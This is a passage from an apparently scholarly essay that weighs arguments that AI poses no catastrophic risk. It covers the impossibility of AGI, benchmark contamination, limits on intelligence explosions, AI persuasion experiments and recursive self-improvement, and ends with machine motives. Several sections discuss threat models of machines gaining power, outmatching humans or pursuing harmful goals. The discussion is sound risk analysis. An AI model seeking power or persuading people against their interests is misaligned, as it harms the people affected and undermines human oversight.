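In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply to two theoretical arguments that AGI must be possible. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which implies that a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units) with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show that training will find that network. They add that the theorem assumes a fixed function and a fixed range of inputs, whereas the human world keeps changing.

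They are right that the theorem doesn't show that anyone can build AGI. Their point about change is less convincing. A person's answer to a question depends on everything said before it, but we can treat the earlier conversation as part of the input, as language models do. And refuting an argument that AGI is possible doesn't prove that AGI is impossible.

The other argument appeals to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, named after the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing and the physicist David Deutsch. According to this principle, a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is one, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith make three replies:

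- The principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved.
- A simulation would need the equations governing the brain and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and nobody can obtain these.
- Even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment.

The last reply sets too high a standard, because the original brain can't predict its environment either. A perfect simulation, with suitable senses and limbs, would cope as well as the person did. The reply about particles is a strong objection to copying a brain atom by atom, but it concerns what people can measure. Landgrebe and Smith write that their thesis is compatible with "in-principle simulability" and that the models are unobtainable in practice. This claim is much weaker than mathematical impossibility, though they still use the stronger term.

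Rapaport had found the same slide in Landgrebe and Smith's book, from what he calls an "epistemic cannot" (nobody now knows a method) to a "logical cannot" (no method could exist). They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any "known type" of mathematical model, and that "existing" mathematics can't model the nervous system. They rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no future mathematics could do so. Turing's proof about the halting problem establishes a logical "cannot". He supposed that some program could tell, for every program and input, whether the program would eventually stop, and derived a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite his result as an example of mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport notes that they offer no such proof for AGI.

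Without a proof, past successes at approximating complex systems count against the claim that machines will never have general intelligence. Physicists have no general exact solution for the motion of even three bodies under gravity. Yet, as Simon points out, NASA has collected a sample from an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought it back to Earth. Other complex systems are much harder to approximate than the motion of asteroids, but it is an engineering question how much harder they are and how accurate an intelligent machine would have to be.

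### The evidence from benchmarks

People who expect AGI often point to rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith challenge this evidence, mainly with the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. The best systems had scored near 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on that subset. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some official solutions without working them out, which suggests that their training data contained the answers.

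Other benchmarks have similar problems. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess what the hidden options were, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

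Landgrebe and Smith use SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark whose designers tried to keep the problems out of training data, to show how much the flaws matter. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it at its release, while comparable models scored above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder. The 23 percent figure describes only the models of that time, so it doesn't show a limit on what later models can do.

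A benchmark with many broken tasks can still be informative. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 tasks were broken and a model passed 80. Even if those 80 included every broken task, the model would have passed 50 of the 70 sound ones, or about 71 percent. Leaked answers are harder to allow for, because researchers can rarely rule them out or tell how many passes resulted from them.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with really new material will show that machines can't handle anything absent from their training. They say the SWE-bench Pro tasks came from code that was not publicly available, so even a score of 23 percent counts against this prediction. They acknowledge that flawed benchmarks can't prove their thesis, because it covers every possible machine and the flaws are in particular tests. The scores can't prove the opposite either, because success at programming doesn't establish success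 across the whole range of human tasks. But such success makes it harder to believe that machines can only repeat what they have seen.

### The intractability proof

Landgrebe and Smith offer no formal theorem, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) do in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning roughly that the computing time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic project could finish.

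They imagine an engineer who can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves acceptably more often than random guessing would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of acceptable ones in situation s, and n measures the size of the situation's description. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The engineer may fail most of the time, provided the chance of finding such a program isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

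The proof that AI-by-Learning is hard shows that a fast method for it would also quickly solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They must say which is true. Anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could apply it to the samples and check whether the resulting program beats chance. Computer scientists believe nobody can solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and if they are right, there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

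In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof uses D in a different sense from the problem description. The description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer could efficiently generate, including ones that look like random noise to anyone without the key. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on those distributions, so it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If the method has to work for every distribution, the theorem is valid, but it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

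Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, someone predicting a chess player's next move can ignore every illegal one. Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if it worked, would rule out something researchers have already done. If the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took the place of human behaviour, the same steps would show that no one can train a program to recognise what is in the photographs, but researchers trained one in 2012.

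To repair the proof, defenders would need to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important to general intelligence. One candidate is following algorithms, because some algorithms produce outputs that are very hard to predict. But people have little working memory and usually follow long algorithms on paper, and if the training data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. Unlearnable behaviour is easy to find, but it may not matter to general intelligence. For example, no program can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, random, single-use key, but people can't predict them either.

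It would also have to allow for the assumptions that engineers build into their programs. Some neural networks learn from images easily because their structure suits images. According to a 2024 account in Neerlandistiek of one of van Rooij's talks, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and much of machine learning consists of finding good assumptions. Good assumptions for AGI might not exist, or people might never find them, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is achievable.

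Even a successful repair would apply only to AGI built by learning from examples of human behaviour, not to programs that learn by trial and error or that people design by hand. Bui's argument in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) is also limited to one approach. He argues that neural networks of the current kind can't produce AGI at any scale. If he is right, engineers will need a different design, and he sketches principles for one.

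### The brain as an existence proof

The most familiar reason for thinking AGI possible is that brains exist. David Chalmers developed this into two arguments in *The Singularity* (2010). The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and emulating it would produce human-level AI. The evolution argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can too. Both conclusions assume that nothing intervenes, such as a global disaster or a decision not to build such machines.

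Landgrebe and Smith dispute the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain, and their point about 10²⁶ particles has some force against the most literal form of emulation. The evolution argument doesn't depend on that premise. It is also a problem for their view that engineering intelligence requires a predictive mathematical model, because natural selection produced brains without one. Training a neural network is similar in that engineers specify a goal and a method of adjustment but don't work out the finished program's behaviour in advance.

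Brains show that a little over a kilogram of ordinary matter, running on about 20 watts, can support general intelligence, so any argument that would also rule out brains is wrong. But they don't show that a digital computer can support it. Penrose accepts that brains are physical but denies that they are computers. Someone who agrees with him could still expect artificial intelligence in another material. Simon mentions neural organoids, programmable assemblies of living nerve cells, which he thinks have the features of complex systems even if nothing in a computer does.

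The existence of brains also doesn't show that people can build such a thing, or when. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and tested an enormous number of animals. Engineers can plan ahead, which evolution can't, but nobody knows how much of that search they can skip. Evolution may also have been extremely lucky. Intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however improbable that was, so human existence is weak evidence that the process is easy to repeat. To get from physical possibility to a probability by some date, Chalmers needs bridging premises about engineering and human choices. (How far any machine could go beyond the human level is a separate question.)

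None of the three impossibility arguments justifies 90 percent confidence that machines will never have general intelligence. Each needs a premise that its defenders haven't established. One assumes that people can recognise that whatever system describes their reasoning is consistent, another that only an accurate model of a complex system could match its abilities, and the third that human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary distribution. Someone may still doubt that AGI will arrive in the next few decades, but that doubt has to be based on evidence about the pace of research.

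### Dangerous machines without general intelligence

Even if one of these arguments worked, concluding that AI is safe would also require the premise that only a machine with general intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Landgrebe and Smith's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, assumes something like this.

A machine that fails at even one important kind of human task doesn't have general intelligence. But the standard argument that AI is dangerous requires only that a machine be very good at whatever helps it gain power. A system could be hopeless at comforting a child or understanding a pun and still be better than any human at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Human reasoning is limited too, yet humans have great power over chimpanzees. Simon argues against Landgrebe and Smith that even if there are limits on how well any computer can deal with its environment, machines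 might still outperform people at many of the tasks that matter for power.

Many disputes about whether machines are intelligent don't bear on how dangerous they are. The philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argue that language models already have human-level intelligence. Readers of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports debated that claim under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Feser (2026), by contrast, objects to any definition on which calculators and chess programs count as intelligent, because he thinks it fails to separate intelligence from mimicry. Feser may be right about what the word means, but a program that mimics a skilled burglar well enough to open a safe can still be used to steal the money. For the same reason, John Searle's view that a program could converse without understanding anything doesn't change the risk.

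A machine can also be dangerous because of the people who use it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy note that even a good machine is disastrous in the wrong hands, and a state or an individual who wanted to kill many people would not need the machine to have a will or general intelligence. People can also cause harm without meaning to. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for outages at Amazon in March 2026, after programmers used systems that didn't account for how the surrounding software worked. Those outages were far from catastrophic, but the same failure would do more harm in a system that controls weapons or a power grid. Someone convinced that machines will never have good judgement has an extra reason to worry about people who rely on them as if they did.

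A sound proof that AGI is impossible would still lower the estimated risk from AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 percent chance of AGI, and puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 15 percent if AGI arrives and 3 percent if it doesn't. Her total is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.03, or about 10 percent. If the proof convinced her, her estimate would fall to 3 percent. No proof about general intelligence could lower it further, because the remaining risk comes from machines without general intelligence. To reduce that risk, someone would have to show that machines can't acquire the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, or that nothing would lead them, or the people who control them, to use those abilities that way.

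## Is there a ceiling on what greater intelligence could do?

If machines can match human intelligence, they may also exceed it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would soon leave people far behind.

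### When self-improvement explodes

Suppose the first such machine has an ability of 100 and designs a successor with an ability of 110. If each later gain is 80 percent as large as the one before, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. They total less than 50 however many machines follow, so ability never reaches 150. If every gain is 10, ability rises steadily and eventually passes any level. If each machine improves on its designer by 10 percent, growth is exponential, and the 73rd successor has more than 1,000 times the original ability.

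The pace also depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns would fit into two years. Physical limits would stop the process before it got that far, but ability might still rise enormously.

Good's premise that each machine could design a better one holds in all these cases, including the one that stops at 150. His conclusion needs a further premise about the size and speed of the gains. Chalmers supplied one in 2010 with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom offered an equation:

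rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If the machine does the work itself, the effort is roughly proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt = cI for some constant c, and intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI². In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and would become infinite at 18 months.

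But recalcitrance could also rise, as Benthall (2015) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort and intelligence grows at a constant rate. If it rises with the square of intelligence, growth keeps slowing but never stops. So an argument against an intelligence explosion does not by itself establish a ceiling. It may show only that machines will take longer to reach a given level.

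### Reasons to expect slower growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that accelerating growth would continue until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He begins by arguing that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, because fast growth often ends. For example, a model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Chalmers supports his thesis by arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas.

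His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The computer industry likewise needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. This growth in effort undermines Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance, which is based on the premise that roughly constant effort produced past hardware progress.

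The hardware figures are less discouraging, though, if the product can also do the research. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistor count by about three million. If each hundredfold increase in computing power had supplied 2.4 times as much research effort, that would have been enough to keep the doublings on schedule. People had to provide the extra effort because transistors couldn't do research, but AI systems might provide some of it themselves.

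Thorstad's third reason is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories all take time to build. This is a strong objection to an intelligence explosion lasting days, but it's less reassuring about the danger overall, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

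The fourth is physical constraints. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces more heat than a chip can safely handle. Engineers can sometimes get around such limits with a different design, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they look for one.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

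However, whether improvement is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line is improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad is right to ask people who predict an explosion what they are measuring, but the same question applies to his own evidence.

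His reasons justify doubting any forecast that simply assumes an explosion, but he doesn't claim that one is physically impossible or give a probability for it. Except for the physical constraints, his reasons are more about how fast machines improve than how capable they could eventually become.

### Can a machine think its way to better predictions?

Benthall tries to show that one important ability, prediction, is hard to improve from the inside. He models a reasoner that uses Bayes' rule,

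P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

to work out the probability of a hypothesis H from data D. The reasoner can improve its predictions in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with a better prior, P(H), the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. But it has no intelligent way to change this by reflection alone, because any good reason for a change would have to come from data.
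- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

If a machine can only rewrite its own program, its predictions eventually stop improving. Benthall concludes that society should worry less about runaway intelligence and more about who controls data and storage.

We can know that a limit exists without knowing how far away it is. For most realistic problems nobody can carry out the full Bayesian calculation, so every reasoner approximates, and some approximations are much better than others. Astronomers knew for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 without new measurements of Mercury, using a hypothesis nobody else had considered. A machine that was better at finding hypotheses could learn a lot from the data people already have.

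*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that recursive improvement doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself, and can involve many AI agents working with human researchers and growing data centres. Benthall accepts that outside resources matter, and thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely if they become harder to find as the machine improves. Bayes' rule can't settle whether they do, because that depends on the world, and Benthall says his argument is not decisive.

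### Physics, chaos and complexity

The physicist Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine can break the laws of physics or compute anything beyond the reach of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. Both limits also apply to people, and there is no reason to think that people are close to them. For example, signals in electronic circuits can travel about a million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, which travel at roughly 100 metres a second.

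Chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially, sets a tighter limit on forecasting. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

People can often manage what they can't forecast. A driver doesn't know every turn of the wheel she will make in the next hour, but she reaches the right town by correcting her course. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, cites a remark attributed to John von Neumann that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Control also has limits, since it requires noticing a disturbance in time and having the means to correct it. Chaos is therefore a good objection to scenarios in which a machine plans every step of its rise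 in advance, but a weaker one to scenarios in which it adapts as it goes.

A third limit comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its human designers could produce only a machine 1.4 times as intelligent as those humans, and so less intelligent than itself. Gwern answers that the machine could do better by copying itself. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, and a capable machine might obtain more.

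Theorems about hard problems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. For example, nobody knows a method that quickly solves every case of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Yet researchers have solved an example with 85,900 cities exactly, and for one with 1,904,711 cities they have found a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest.

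Gwern also argues that a small advantage can have large effects. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and the best program in 2016 was rated about 3358. The Elo formula gives the program an expected score of 94 percent in a single game. If we ignore draws, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8 percent of the time.

Chess is a favourable example for this argument, because the rules never change and luck plays little part. In a war or a business venture, one piece of bad luck can outweigh many slightly better decisions. Some problems are also hard in typical cases and have no useful approximate answer. A good encryption scheme is designed that way, and greater intelligence might not help anyone break it directly (though it might help them steal the key). But Gwern's examples do show that limits on computation don't imply limits on power, which is all Gwern needs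 to show. Anyone who wants to derive a ceiling from complexity has to identify the tasks that matter for gaining power and show that better approximate solutions to them would help little.

### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines can far surpass people at games like chess, but argue that people are already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

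A forecaster can be close to the ceiling on accuracy and still lose money to a better one. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and nothing anyone could find out beforehand would change that figure. Forecasts are scored by their squared error, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 60 percent scores 0.22. If the second forecaster sells bets at her own odds, the first can make an average profit of 17 percent on each one.

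In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI systems but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute found AI roughly level with superforecasters, the people with the best records, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions went beyond geopolitics to include the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak beyond a ship's passengers, according to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*.

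These results don't refute the forecasting prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie with superforecasters if people are near the limit. A single tournament also involves luck, and the winner didn't have to beat a trained team using software. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, compares such results to exhibition matches. The systems may also be weaker on other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

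However, nothing suggests that the systems have stopped improving. They still fail to open some web pages, and *Telling the Future* estimates that a model can do research in half an hour that would take the paper's author a week. If AI clearly outperforms the best human teams on geopolitical questions, the prediction will have failed.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about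 eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that let them study the AI's methods and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tournament entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
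| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The tie might suggest that people are near the limit of what a short message can achieve, but nobody outside an experiment has to restrict the AI in this way.

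In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Donating is a real action that costs the donor money, but it isn't clearly against the donor's interests, and neither is changing one's mind about a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction is therefore still untested. The results do count against their reason for it, because trained, well-paid people were well short of the limit of persuasion, at least in text. The result might be different face to face, or when the persuader is someone the listener has known for years.

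### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The intelligence explosion was once a purely theoretical idea, but researchers can now look for the feedback that it requires. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research produces better algorithms. They ask when progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. In their model, this happens when

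a × b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which algorithms improve in the long run for each 1 percent increase in research effort. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown roughly threefold a year. b is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. c is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5. The loop therefore keeps accelerating on its own only if one extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 percent.

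Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure using the index's 16-point rise between two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the start of that period, the productivity gain is about 9 percent per point. That falls short of the threshold, and the researchers think the engineers probably overestimated their gains. In a wider survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only 4 percent per point.

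However, the average may understate recent gains. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the gain would be 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. Some evidence suggests that the effect is growing. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, models released in 2025 did better half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did better 64 percent of the time. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

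There is also evidence that the loop will stay weak. By one estimate, experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and an AI with excellent ideas would still have to wait for experiments to run. Some improvements to algorithms help only in larger training runs, so progress might stall without more chips. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some kinds of improvement also have low ceilings. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

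Cunningham and colleagues also warn that progress might accelerate only on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. It is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so even this narrow acceleration could increase the danger.

The data neither show that an intelligence explosion is under way nor rule one out. The central estimate is within a factor of two of the threshold, and it relies on people's impressions of their own productivity.

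### How much ability does a catastrophe require?

A ceiling on machine ability limits the danger only if it lies below the ability needed to cause a catastrophe. People who predict an intelligence explosion often imagine machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. Showing that no such machine will exist would not make humanity safe if a less capable machine could cause a catastrophe.

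Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe is harder to make without an intelligence explosion. Slower growth gives people time to respond and makes it less likely that a single machine will outpace all its rivals. Anyone making that case must also explain how a machine with more ordinary advantages, such as skill at hacking or access to money, could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably do neither.

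These demands are fair, but they don't show that the threshold is high, because a modest difference in intelligence can make a very large difference in power. Gwern points out that animals already get diminishing returns from larger brains. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever. Humans have about 113 times as many as a cat, presumably also with diminishing returns, yet they have driven many species to extinction and been to the moon.

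A ceiling on how intelligent one machine can be doesn't limit how many copies there are or how fast they work. A million AI strategists no better than the best human generals might still outmatch any army. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. The AI only tied with the debaters when it was held to human speed, but it beat them when it worked at its own speed.

Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident that no machine will ever be much more intelligent than the best humans, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a catastrophe would require more intelligence than that. If the two judgements are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that machines will never be intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe, so her estimate of the risk can be at most 60 percent. Even if she became certain that this ceiling exists, the maximum would fall only to 50 percent. To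 lower it further, she would have to show that human-level intelligence is not enough for a catastrophe even when the machines are numerous, fast and cheap.

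## Would an intelligent machine lack harmful motives?

A machine able to cause a catastrophe might never have a reason to cause one. Some people accept that machines could become far more capable than humans but still expect them to be safe because of what the machines would or wouldn't want.

### Do machines want anything?

The philosopher John Searle held that machines want nothing. In his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer running a program does only what the man does, so Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

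In 2014 he applied this to AI risk in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review that covered Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, and that it is therefore unrealistic to fear that they will set out on their own to destroy us. He granted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognise.

Many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion about understanding. Some say the man is only part of a larger system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. But the danger from AI doesn't depend on who is right, because the room behaves exactly as it would if it understood Chinese.

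To be dangerous in the way Bostrom fears, a machine must direct its behaviour toward an outcome, but it need not feel any desire. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals. A chess program meets this test because it reaches checkmate against many different defences, whether or not it wants to win. Bostrom even allows for a superintelligence so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes an endnote in which he disagrees with Searle about whether machines could have real thoughts, but calls the question irrelevant to his book.

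Someone who is certain that Searle is right about minds therefore cannot use that view to put an upper bound on the risk. They would also have to assume that nothing without real desires can pursue an outcome effectively, and chess programs are already a counterexample.

A more promising version of the argument is that people might be able to build very capable systems whose behaviour isn't organised toward outcomes in the world. Bales and colleagues report that the engineer Eric Drexler thinks this both possible and desirable. If everyone built only such systems, no machine would pursue a harmful goal of its own. But systems that pursue goals are useful, so developers have a reason to build them. In 2023, for example, programmers released Auto-GPT, which gave a language model internet access and set it to work on multi-step tasks. Training a system on complex tasks might also produce unintended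 goal-directed behaviour. If a reader sees only a 10 percent chance that everyone will avoid building goal-directed systems, the argument limits the probability that a machine will pursue a harmful goal of its own to at most 90 percent.

### Would intelligence bring goodness?

Another argument is that a superintelligence's motives would be good. People who reason well can see through bad arguments for cruelty, so a machine that reasoned far better than any human might also behave better. Dung (2024) rejects this argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* but takes its appeal seriously, citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany.

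Armstrong lists several scientists who did evil things, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize winner and committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons research. These cases show that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness in people, though it may still make goodness more likely. Even a strong tendency for intelligent people to be good might come from the social instincts and upbringing that most people share, and a machine need not have either.

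The argument is more ambitious than an appeal to human examples, because it is supposed to apply to any sufficiently intelligent agent. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, identifies three claims that it needs:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

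Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, supplies only the first claim. An objective truth can be unknown, and learning it need not change how anyone acts. For example, nobody knows how many grains of sand are on Boracay, and few people would live differently if they found out.

The claim that moral knowledge brings motivation is a form of moral internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism. Only 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism, and 45 percent favoured the opposite view. Treating these shares as probabilities gives a crude sense of the difficulty, since the chance that both realism and internalism are true would then be between 7 and 41 percent. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the chance is probably well below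 41 percent.

Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't protect anyone even if it were true. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist has to say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, and only uses the word as other people do. Describing the professor's state of mind this way doesn't make the professor any less likely to steal. Similarly, a machine might explain better than any human why killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and the internalist would deny only that it had made a real moral judgement.

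If a defender replies that such a machine isn't superintelligent because it hasn't fully grasped the moral truth, then grasping that truth must take more than skill at reasoning. The defender would need a new argument that highly skilled reasoners will also acquire whatever else is required. Bostrom points out that a machine could lack some faculty needed for full moral understanding and still be superb at planning. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override the moral one. A machine might then want to do right but want something else much more.

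A machine that needs people's cooperation might also treat them well out of self-interest. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways that intelligence might lead to kindness, including this one, and conclude that none is likely to be enough unless designers plan for it. Self-interest gives a machine a reason to cooperate only as long as cooperation is useful to it.

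### Would the moral truth favour human survival?

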